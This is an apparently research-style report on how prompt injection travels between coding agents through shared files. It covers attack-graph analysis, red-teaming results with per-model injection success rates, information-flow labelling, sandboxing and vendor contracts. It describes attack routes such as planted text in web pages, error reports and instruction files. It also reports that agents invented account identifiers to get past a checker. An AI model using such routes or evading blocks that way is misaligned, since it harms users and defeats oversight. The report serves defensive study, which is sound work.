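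Coding agents have many routes that bypass an MCP proxy. If the editor agent uses its built-in file tool to write text from a web page to a file F, the proxy may never detect the change or record where the text came from. When the terminal agent loads F the next day, the proxy has no budget to apply, or treats F as an ordinary project file.

A custodian for K would still help, because it checks the deployment itself, whatever route the instruction took. It might release only code the developer approved, and neither agent could read the credential. The terminal agent could still delete local files or misuse another token, so the developer would need a similar check or a sandbox for each of those operations.

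## Can attack graphs and program analysis find the dangerous paths?

The example with the editor and terminal agents has only six nodes, so a person can find both paths to the cloud credential by looking. A working stack might have 40 tools, dozens of files and several credentials, and it may change every week. Network administrators had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they needed to work out how an intruder could move from machine to machine. Researchers developed attack graphs so that a program could find those routes.

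### How MulVAL derives attack paths

An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine several weaknesses, each giving the access that the next requires. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) described a tool that could pick out paths that were likely to succeed or required little effort. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) took a logic-based approach instead, and researchers still use and extend the program.

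MulVAL uses facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. The facts describe the network, including which programs run on each machine, which accounts they run under, which known bugs they have, and which machines can connect to which others. The rules describe what an attacker can do under certain conditions. For example, if a program has a bug that outsiders can exploit and the attacker can connect to it, the attacker can run code with that program's privileges. From there the attacker may be able to connect to other machines, which meets the conditions of further rules. MulVAL works out everything the attacker could gain and compares it with a policy that lists who may access what.

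The first version of MulVAL needed only 24 rules, because each rule describes a general method of attack instead of a particular bug. A scanner supplies new bugs as facts, so the rules seldom have to change. Ou and colleagues could analyze networks of thousands of machines with it in seconds. MulVAL also found a policy violation on a real network with hundreds of users, and the administrators acted on the finding.

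One of MulVAL's rules closely fits shared configuration files. It assumes that an attacker who can change a user's files can gain that user's privileges, because the user might later run an altered program. A terminal agent that loads an altered instruction file is in much the same position as that user.

### Three rules for a developer stack

Three rules in this style are enough for the path through the instruction file:

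```
steered(Agent)        :- takesIn(Agent, Text), tainted(Text).
tainted(File)         :- steered(Agent), canWrite(Agent, File).
reachable(Credential) :- steered(Agent), canUse(Agent, Credential).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Text is tainted if a stranger may have influenced it, and an agent that takes in tainted text counts as steered. A steered agent can taint any file it can write, and it puts any credential it can use within the stranger's reach. The example supplies five facts:

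```
tainted(webPage).
takesIn(editor, webPage).
canWrite(editor, instructions).
takesIn(terminal, instructions).
canUse(terminal, cloudKey).
```

Anyone can now run the rules by hand:

1. The editor agent takes in a tainted web page, so the first rule gives steered(editor).
2. The editor agent can write the instruction file, so the second rule gives tainted(instructions).
3. The terminal agent takes in that file, so the first rule gives steered(terminal).
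4. The terminal agent can use the cloud credential, so the third rule gives reachable(cloudKey).

No rule adds anything after that, so the program stops. It can also print the derivation of each conclusion. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), which applies the method to software supply chains, points out that a derivation shows exactly which facts and rules lead to a compromise. If the developer makes the instruction file read-only for the editor agent, the third fact no longer holds and the derivation ends after step 1.

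A rule can also require two abilities at once, which the effective-authority formula couldn't express. Spera's example of writing and running a file becomes:

```
runsAnyCode(Agent) :- canWrite(Agent, File), canRun(Agent, File).
```

The calculation always finishes because Datalog rules can't create new components. Each of the first three rules draws conclusions about one component at a time, so a stack with *n* components allows at most 3*n* of these conclusions. More generally, *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT* (2019) explains that the number of facts and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ruling out new components avoids the undecidable cases that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found, but it also means the analysis omits anything the stack might create later.

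MulVAL also assumes that attackers never lose what they have gained. Attack graph tools commonly make this assumption to simplify the analysis and handle larger networks (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015, *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*). It is less accurate for coding agents, because planted text normally disappears from an agent's context when the session ends. The three rules also don't account for the order of events, so they would report a path even if the terminal agent loaded the instruction file only before the editor agent changed it.

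### How accurate are the predictions?

Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL's predictions against real attacks. They set up 199 target machines in eight fictitious organizations, and two teams of Swedish defense specialists spent two days trying to break in. A commercial vulnerability scanner supplied MulVAL's data. The teams compromised 29 percent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as vulnerable.

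The researchers mainly blamed the scanner and MulVAL's interpretation of vulnerability data, and saw little reason to doubt the logic. The machines had more outdated software than usual, and the simulated users opened every link and attachment, so the 29 percent figure doesn't apply to an ordinary company. But it shows that correct logic can produce very wrong results when the facts are incomplete, as they will be for anyone assessing a developer stack.

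Newer scanners and language models haven't removed the problem. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) gave MulVAL facts from three current scanners, along with rules that language models had helped to write. MulVAL derived a successful attack for each of 54 web-security exercises with known solutions, usually within half a minute. But on average its attack paths contained only 53.7 percent of the kinds of weakness that the solutions required, and in 24 exercises they contained none. On average, 83.9 percent of the paths were unrelated to the known solution, although a few may have been real alternatives.

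A derived path is therefore only a reason to investigate further, as the Red Hat study's six failed alerts also suggested. Each rule also needs checking, because an overly broad rule can produce hundreds of useless paths.

Newer tools can also help choose a remedy. *i-EXAM* (Podder, Ganim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds attack paths in a network and proposes changes that remove them while keeping its services connected. Fixes to a developer stack must also preserve the connections it needs, because the smallest cut set may stop an agent from doing its job. The program offers several sets of changes because the cost of each change is hard to capture exactly. Its guarantees apply only to its model of the network, so an unrecorded connection could still leave a path open.

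### ATAG: MulVAL with language models

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications made up of several AI agents. It adds facts that record which agents take user input, which tools each agent has, and which agents exchange messages or share stored data. The fact about shared data would suit two agents that use the same AGENTS.md. Another fact identifies the language model behind each agent, because the model takes the place of a vulnerable program.

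MulVAL could draw on public databases of software bugs, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. Their database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, based on three papers and their own experiments. Each record described an attack on a particular model version and, where available, how often it succeeded.

The researchers tried ATAG on a trip planner and an automated email responder, both running on GPT-4o mini. For the trip planner, ATAG derived a path through all three agents, from an instruction planted in the user's request to dangerous advice in the finished itinerary.

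The case studies show that ATAG can represent attacks the researchers already had in mind. They are weaker evidence that it would find new ones, because its rules are much more specific than MulVAL's. One set of rules covers spreading misinformation and another covers leaking data, and each closely follows the steps of its scenario. Covering a different kind of attack would probably require more rules, which gives up much of MulVAL's original advantage.

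### What made Android apps easier to analyze

The closest precedent in software comes from Android phones, where one app can act as Hardy's confused deputy for another. Suppose a weather app has permission to read the phone's location and offers a forecast service to other apps. If its replies include the location and it doesn't check which app sent the request, a game without that permission can learn where the user is. Someone who reviewed each app separately could miss this, because the game never reads the phone's location itself and the weather app has a good reason to read it.

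Android's design greatly helps analysts find such leaks. Each app has a manifest, a file that declares its permissions and most of the components that other apps can contact. Apps communicate largely through structured messages called intents, and Android's rules determine which component receives each one. An analysis program can read the manifests, infer from the code which intents an app might send, and match them with possible recipients. It then adds these links to the call graph and follows data across them, for instance from the location service in one app to a network connection in another. Wang and colleagues cite FlowDroid and IccTA as Android analyzers that model how the platform starts components and passes messages between them.

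This was workable because apps declare their interfaces and all run on a single platform. The same delivery rules apply to every app, so researchers had to model them only once. Android also normally runs each app under its own user account, which stops apps from changing one another's private files. The analysis still has gaps, since an app can choose a message's destination at run time or load extra code later.

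A mixed developer stack has only part of this. MCP servers declare their tools and parameters, much as a manifest declares components. But no declaration covers the fact that Claude Code will load a file that Cursor can write. The agents also have no common delivery rules, and they usually run under the same user account. Vendors could provide much of what is missing by publishing a machine-readable list of the files that each version of an agent loads, writes and runs.

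Even then, a coding agent's response to a sentence would depend on a language model, whereas an Android component handles a message with fixed code that an analyst can read.

### How AgentFlow uses the same idea

Programs built with agent frameworks are easier to analyze than finished coding agents because the developer declares the connections in code. AgentFlow, the analyzer by Wang and colleagues, recognizes 143 constructs for declaring these connections in five frameworks, such as giving an agent a tool or letting it hand work to another agent.

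AgentFlow builds three graphs over the same components. The first records which components belong together, the second where control can pass, and the third where data can flow. If a tool requires approval, the approval rule appears as a separate node between the agent and the tool.

AgentFlow reports a dangerous route only when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can enter the tool's arguments. This test is stricter than looking for any connection between a prompt and a tool. AgentFlow reported such routes in 238 programs, or 4.4 percent of the collection. The most common danger was sending data out, which affected 129 of these programs, followed by file access in 74.

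Wang and colleagues also checked 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no report, and found nine real risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most involved custom wrappers around commands or tools, or connections that the program made only while running. AgentFlow reported nothing in more than 95 percent of the programs, so even a modest miss rate could leave many risks undiscovered, although some of those programs may have no sensitive tools.

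The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per program, and the median graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges. Limited computing power evidently doesn't prevent a similar analysis of mixed stacks.

### How fast the search grows

If a stack has *n* tools, an assessor who wants to test every ordered pair has *n*(*n* − 1) tests to run. For chains of four different tools, the number is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3). With 40 tools, this gives

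40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs

40 × 39 × 38 × 37 = 2,193,360 ordered four-tool chains.

At one minute per test, the pairs would take 26 hours and the four-tool chains more than four years.

Finding out whether any path exists takes far less work than listing every chain and testing it on real software. A search can mark each tool when it first reaches it and not explore it again, so it follows each of the 1,560 possible links at most once. In SCAN-MCP, Zha and colleagues kept the larger task manageable by searching only for paths of limited length between tools that their labels had linked.

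*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar links to test agents across many services. For each tool, a language model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes or returns, and what harm could follow. One tool is linked to a second if the first tool's effect can meet one of the second tool's needs. For example, creating a document meets a sharing tool's need for a document to share.

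With 914 tools from 30 simulated services, the researchers' graph had 29,367 links, about 3.5 percent of the 834,482 possible ordered pairs. If the same share of pairs were linked in a stack of 40 tools and the links were spread at random, the expected number of four-tool chains would fall to about

2,193,360 × 0.0352³ ≈ 96.

Real links tend to cluster around popular tools, so the true number could be much higher. Testing that many would still be far more practical than testing two million.

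X-AgentRed starts from a tool that could cause harm and follows links backward at random, for up to 12 steps. It then generates an ordinary user request that might lead an agent along that path, and runs the request in the simulated services. In one scenario, a user asked only for a summary for the billing team. The agent prepared the summary and posted a customer's details to a channel that an outside collections company could read.

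Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios for each of four models. They counted a scenario as harmful only if two judging models both classified it as harmful. The table also shows the results for STAC, an earlier method in which a language model generates the chains itself.

| Model tested | STAC | X-AgentRed | X-AgentRed if one judge were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
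| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.4% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| Average | 10.5% | 19.2% | 43.1% |

Agents also used a wider range of tools with the graph, averaging 41.5 percent of them compared with 13.9 percent with STAC. This supports the idea that a language model without a graph proposes familiar combinations. But the comparison uses only one run of each method, and the researchers didn't give the methods equal effort.

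All such percentages need to be read with caution. As the last column shows, accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, more than the average gap between the two methods. The scenarios were also built to go wrong, and a language model simulated the services, so the 19.2 percent figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests cause harm.

### How often do agents follow planted text?

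A network exploit is code, and an attacker who meets its conditions can often expect it to work. An influence edge in a developer stack works only when a model follows the planted text, and researchers have measured very different rates of success.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by planting instructions in the feedback they receive from software they are working with, such as error messages from a colleague's service. Five models running in a research program carried out the instructions in 94.8 percent of 3,000 trials. The rate was 61.3 percent for Codex and 58.7 percent for Claude Code. Both products resisted openly dangerous requests better than ones that resembled routine maintenance.

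In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the task and the planted text exactly the same and changed only where the text appeared.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A static file about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Feedback on the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An assessor cannot use a single rate for either model across every edge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than the other model when the text was in a static file but less safe in the other two places. Using the feedback rate for a static file would overstate the danger more than tenfold. None of these rates can safely be applied to the edge from an instruction file like AGENTS.md to the terminal agent, because the agent loads that file as guidance to follow.

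Tenet Security planted instructions in reports from Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, to attack coding agents that read them. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real-world targets. Muncaster gives neither the number of trials nor a separate rate for each agent, so readers can't compare Cursor's vulnerability with Codex's. Tenet specializes in security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

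The figure may also be out of date. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on June 3, 2026. The filter may have lowered the success rate without any change to the agents, though it doesn't solve the general problem.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the editor agent copies planted text from a web page into the instruction file 90 percent of the time, and that the terminal agent follows such text 50 percent of the time. Nobody has measured these two rates. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is

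0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

An attacker may get more than one chance. If there are five tries and they too are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

A path that fails more often than it works would then almost certainly work at least once in a week of daily attempts. ATAG does the first of these calculations by multiplying risk scores along a path.

Independence is a poor assumption for both calculations, but it can cause a larger error in the second. If the two rates in the first are right, the answer must lie between 0.4 and 0.5 however closely the steps are related. The error can be much larger for longer paths. Four steps that each work half the time have about a 6 percent chance of all working if they are independent, but a 50 percent chance if the same texts succeed at every step, which could happen if all four agents use the same model. Jung and colleagues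 found that longer planned paths were not consistently less harmful, which is hard to reconcile with multiplying a fixed rate at every step.

The 50 percent also has to be measured on text that the editor agent has already copied and perhaps reworded. If a researcher measured it on the original text, the two numbers shouldn't be multiplied.

Repeated tries are rarely independent because they often use the same text on the same model. Suppose that half of all planted texts work 90 percent of the time and the other half never work. The average is still 45 percent. But with one text chosen at random and tried five times, the chance of at least one success is

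0.5 × (1 − 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.50,

instead of 0.95.

An attacker who learns from failures could do much better than the average suggests. X-AgentRed improves its scenarios between rounds, so Jung and colleagues describe its five rounds as one adaptive run instead of independent trials. For GLM-5.2, the share of harmful scenarios rose from 20 percent in the first round to 44 percent in the second, then fell to 28 percent by the fifth. Anyone who measured only one round could have reached quite a different conclusion about the model.

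### Why a measured rate goes out of date

A new model release can change the rate of every influence edge that leads to that model without changing the graph. Vendors may train the new model to resist known attacks, while attackers look for wording that works on it. A more capable model might notice a suspicious instruction, or be better at carrying out a complicated one. It isn't obvious in advance whether a rate will rise or fall, and the table from Fu and colleagues suggests that a model can improve in one place and get worse in another.

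Changes to the program around the model, such as its approval prompts or the way it presents tool results, can also alter the rate while the model's name stays the same. Gandhi and colleagues sensibly used the model version to help identify each record in their database, but with 44 records for 37 versions, most versions had only one. A stack assessment would also need the agent's version, the place where the text appears, the number of trials and the date.

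### Worst-case and probabilistic models

Sommestad and Sandström distinguish two ways to read an attack graph. In a possibilistic reading, the graph includes every attack with any chance of success, while in a probabilistic reading, the attacks in it should be likely to succeed. The three Datalog rules are possibilistic because they treat an agent as steered whenever it takes in tainted text.

Like the effective-authority formula, this worst-case approach doesn't depend on the latest measurements. But it gives a 2 percent edge the same weight as a 98 percent edge, so it can't show which of 50 paths to deal with first.

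Probabilities can be used to rank paths, but they can make a dangerous path look safe. A 2 percent chance may be acceptable for a random mistake, but an attacker can try hundreds of times, change the wording and choose the easiest path. The numbers also look more exact than they are. If the terminal agent's rate could be anywhere from 2 to 98 percent and the steps are independent, the invented path has a chance of about 2 to 88 percent, and a single estimate of 45 percent hides that range.

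An assessor can use worst-case rules to find the paths and measured rates only to decide which to examine first. A low rate is a poor reason to leave open a path to a credential that could be used to delete a company's data.

Some rankings don't need precise rates. In the worked example, if the terminal agent's host starts declared servers without user approval, the influence edge from the tool-server file works nearly every time, whichever model the agent uses. If the editor agent is equally likely to alter either file, protecting the tool-server file is more urgent than protecting the instruction file, however the next model release changes the instruction file's rate.

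## Can information-flow rules and confinement make combinations safe?

Two older security approaches don't depend on how a model responds to planted text. Information-flow control tracks where content came from and blocks dangerous uses of it. Confinement limits what a program can reach, whatever it has read. Either could block the paths from the web page to the cloud credential, but both have problems when content passes from one vendor's agent to another's.

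### Labels and checks

In an information-flow system, every piece of data has a label, a rule determines the label of anything made from several pieces, and a check at each sink compares the label with a policy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places current agent defenses in a tradition going back to Denning's 1976 work.

The simplest labels for integrity are "trusted" and "untrusted". A combination is trusted only if all its ingredients are. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels,

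trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the label

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes one check for integrity labels and another for confidentiality labels. The integrity check allows an action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and the confidentiality check allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. ChainCaps' shrinking budgets work in much the same way. Here too, one label often covers the model's whole context, so after an agent reads a single untrusted page, everything it produces counts as untrusted.

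### One web page, two agents

Suppose the editor agent and the terminal agent both use integrity labels, and the cloud credential requires a trusted context.

1. The editor agent reads a web page, which has the label "untrusted".
2. The agent's context changes from trusted to untrusted.
3. The agent writes text from that context into the instruction file.
4. The file stores only the text. The label stays in the editor agent's own records.
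5. The next day, the terminal agent loads the file as project instructions and labels them "trusted".
6. The check at the credential finds a trusted context and allows the deployment.

Each agent followed its own rules, but the label disappeared in step 4. If it had stayed with the file, the terminal agent's context would have become untrusted and the check would have stopped the deployment.

The file system is an obvious place to keep the label. Kim and colleagues' system, Flowsh, is a command shell for agents. It stores labels in extended attributes, small records that the operating system keeps with a file but outside its contents. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. It holds back file changes until it has checked the combined label, then saves that label with each changed file. A later command that reads the file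 inherits the label, even in a new session.

Only programs outside the sandbox can alter the labels. Kim and colleagues treat the rest of the user's computer as trusted, which is reasonable for one agent. In the example, however, that would include another vendor's editor agent. If that agent edited an existing file directly, the old "trusted" label could remain on the new text. If it replaced the file, the label could vanish and Flowsh would use a default. A "trusted" default would reopen the path, while an "untrusted" default would close it but also apply to every other unlabeled project file.

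Git also drops the labels, because it doesn't store extended attributes. A colleague who downloads the repository gets AGENTS.md without its label. Labels would work across a stack only if every agent, editor and version-control system that handles the file preserved them and interpreted them the same way.

### What over-tainting costs

Over-tainting means labeling data untrusted or confidential even though no untrusted or confidential content had a real effect on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

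Kim and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by running GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office-style tasks and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They also built 19 attack tasks under the worst-case assumption that an attacker controls everything the model produces once planted text has reached it. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

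| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Of the defenses that stopped every attack, Flowsh completed the most work, but it completed over a third fewer office tasks than the loose sandbox. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

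Approvals recovered most of the loss, raising office-task completion to 88.2 percent with an ideal reviewer who approved every harmless request and refused every harmful one. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the loose sandbox when the reviewer had to approve every call the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe. Real reviewers are less reliable, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether Flowsh's information helps people decide correctly.

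Finer labels would block less work, but they can miss influence that doesn't involve copying. An agent might read a secret file and use its contents to choose which of two public web pages to request. Neither request contains any of the secret, but the choice reveals something about it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, an earlier labeling system for agents, doesn't cover this kind of influence. A single label for the whole context covers such choices but causes more over-tainting.

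### Giving a blocked agent another way forward

When an action is blocked, an agent may look for another way to do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a checker stopped up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept inventing account identifiers to get past the checks. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from one study of two open-weight models.

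*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers a blocked agent permitted alternatives. Before each tool call, the system works out the label the context would have afterward. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call, because the context contains nothing confidential until the call has begun. The system then checks the actual result before the model receives it.

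If a call fails the check, APPA lists what could make it acceptable, such as a required earlier step, an approval for that exact call, or an approved program that removes sensitive details. The agent can also read the untrusted content in a child branch, a disposable copy of its conversation. The branch can return an answer in a fixed form, such as a number within set limits or a choice from a list, but no free text, so the main conversation never receives the untrusted content itself.

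In the running example, a branch could report whether a documentation page recommends version 2 or version 3 of a library. A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, so APPA treats the answer as untrusted unless the deployment's policy sets a different rule. But a sentence of instructions on the page couldn't reach AGENTS.md through that answer.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and 87 to 91 percent on 20 office scenarios that the researchers wrote. Without protection, agents completed only slightly more of the office scenarios, 90 to 92.5 percent, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 percent of runs.

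Much of that usefulness came from the alternatives. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion of the office scenarios fell from 88 percent to 35.0 percent without the suggested remedies and to 56.5 percent without child branches. No attacks succeeded even then, so blocking alone was enough for security in these tests.

If the 1,320 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true attack rate below

1 − 0.05^(1/1320) ≈ 0.0023,

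or about 0.23 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the runs reused 44 task designs, so they say less than that about new kinds of attack.

APPA also relies on an accurate contract for each tool, which describes what the tool reads, sends and changes. If the contract for a file-writing tool omits that another agent loads the file as instructions, APPA can't take that into account. A customer could run the basic checks at an MCP gateway, but child branches require control over what enters the model's context. For a finished product such as Cursor, that probably requires the vendor's cooperation or routing the model's traffic through a proxy.

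### What a sandbox around one agent leaves out

Confinement works without labels. A sandbox can keep an agent away from credentials and the network even if an attacker fully controls the agent. But it doesn't restrict programs outside the sandbox that later run a file the agent wrote or act on its contents, so an attacker can reach those programs even when the sandbox works as designed.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) connects this gap to a wider problem. Security checks often approve a name, such as a file path, and a later step acts on whatever object the name leads to. Two names can lead to the same file, and one name can lead to different files at different times. A tool outside the sandbox may also recognize a file by its contents, regardless of the name in a rule.

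In Commey's October 2026 design, an agent runs in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a broker, a separate program that carries out requests. The broker finds the actual object an operation would use, applies the policy to it, and checks again at the moment of use. Any program the broker starts runs under the same rules or stricter ones. A human approval covers one operation on one object and works only once.

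Commey ran 74 test attacks. Eight of them were handoffs, which left a file for a tool outside the sandbox to use later.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Handoffs that succeeded | Ordinary operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowed list and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
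| Commey's design | 2 | 14 | 0 of 8 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the list alone had missed, but none of the handoffs. The new design blocked three handoffs and held the other five for review. Both attacks that succeeded against it sent data to a destination the policy allowed. The broker controls where data may go but doesn't track what the data contains, so adding information-flow labels would help.

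Stopping the 14 attacks held for approval depends on a person making the right decision. When Commey removed the approval step and let those requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded. The controls also substantially disrupt ordinary work, since the three workflows that failed needed common operations such as starting another process or creating a separate Python environment.

The evidence comes from a macOS prototype and scripted attacks on one small Python project. The command sandbox only approximates those in commercial products. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in the new system, seven of them confusions between names and objects. All eight are fixed, but their number suggests that others may remain.

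The important limitation for a mixed stack is that the policy has to name the files that other tools will run or follow as instructions. Commey describes these rules as a list that someone must maintain. The paper's default rules cover the configuration folders of Cursor and Claude Code, but the paper doesn't mention Codex's .codex/ folder or AGENTS.md, and the broker allows access to any path that no rule covers. To confine the editor agent, an administrator therefore has to know what the terminal agent loads. When Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md, the editor agent's sandbox would have needed a new rule, even though the editor agent hadn't changed.

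Some files are too central to the work for any such rule. A coding agent has to edit tests, for example, and the developer will run them. Only a review of the changes can show whether those tests are safe.

### How Anthropic contains its own products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, shows that containment boundaries differ even among one vendor's products. The last column of the table applies its account to a mixed stack.

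| Product | Main boundary | Local files another agent might later load |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when running code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | None, because the container has no access to the user's files |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Operating-system sandbox with writing limited to the workspace | Files in the workspace |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work | Virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system | Files in folders the user has shared with write access |

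Users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, so it is risky to rely on approvals for Commey's 14 attacks that were held for approval or for the tasks Flowsh blocked. Claude Code's sandbox helped by reducing the number of prompts by 84 percent.

Cowork's virtual machine keeps stored credentials out of the agent's reach. But Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the user's computer. An assessor who knows only about the virtual machine could therefore miss some of Cowork's most powerful connections. Administrators decide which local servers to allow.

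Cowork's agent needed permission to contact Anthropic's own service, but an outside report showed that the same address would also accept uploads to an attacker's account. Anthropic now allows only requests that carry the session's own token. It concludes that permission to contact an address is effectively permission to use every function available there.

Confinement can also stop attacks that labeling misses. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A labeling system would probably have marked the prompt as trusted because it came from the user. Blocking network access or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak regardless of who wrote the prompt.

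Anthropic warns that instructions planted in persistent files are a growing danger. It also warns against trusting a subagent's report more than the content the subagent read. Both warnings apply equally when the second agent comes from another vendor, whose sandbox Anthropic doesn't control.

### What vendors would have to publish

Customers could check a combination without seeing any vendor's code if each vendor published an assume-guarantee contract. The contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation

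⟨assumption⟩ component ⟨guarantee⟩.

The contracts in the running example might be:

⟨none⟩ editor agent ⟨writes only inside the project⟩

⟨no untrusted text in the instruction file⟩ terminal agent ⟨no untrusted text influences use of the credential⟩.

Both contracts could be true, but the editor agent's guarantee doesn't ensure what the terminal agent assumes, because the instruction file is inside the project. A program could report the mismatch before anyone installed the second product.

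Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Flow Interfaces*, give a formal version of this check. Let *C* be the flows a component creates, *V* the flows its surroundings create, and *P* the flows that must never occur. The combination is safe if

(*C* ∪ *V*)* ∩ *P* = ∅,

where the star adds every flow that results from chaining others together. For the terminal agent, with W as the web page, F as the instruction file and K as the credential,

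*C* = {F → K}, *V* = {W → F}, *P* = {W → K}.

Chaining the two permitted flows produces the forbidden one, so the check fails. The editor agent's vendor could fix this by guaranteeing that web content never reaches F, or the terminal agent's vendor could guarantee that its host loads only approved versions of F. Bartocci and colleagues point out that a forbidden flow can't always be blamed on one side alone, so they add a third kind of rule, for which the component and its surroundings share responsibility.

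To make such checks possible for a developer stack, each vendor would have to publish:

1. every file, memory and outside source the agent loads, and who it assumes could have written each one;
2. everything the agent can write, start or contact, including through its tool servers;
3. any labels the agent attaches to content, and whether they survive when it saves a file;
4. what enforces each guarantee, and in which versions and modes.

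Enforcement needs its own entry because, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains, ordinary software contracts don't transfer directly to agents that take instructions in natural language and behave unpredictably. A promise that the model will ignore planted text is only as reliable as the model's measured rate of ignoring it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) bases its contracts on tool calls, which software can observe. In one example, the contract requires an agent to keep refunds within an authorized limit and assumes that another service supplies valid authorization information.

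Contracts that depend on the order of events are harder to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists contracts between agents as a research direction and explains that verifying several agents together is fundamentally harder computationally than verifying one. Checking which agents may write files that other agents load requires only a graph search, so vendors could start with that check.

Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products are rarely documented in enough detail for anyone to judge how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

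*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial model for what vendors could publish. Its manifests list the files, networks and secrets an MCP server needs, and a separate program enforces those limits without changes to the server. The researchers generated manifests automatically from source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9 percent correct as written.

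Such a manifest covers much of the second item on the list, but it can't prevent misuse of access it permits. Like a bill of materials for a single server, it also doesn't show which other programs load the files the server writes, so the customer would still need the coding agents' contracts.
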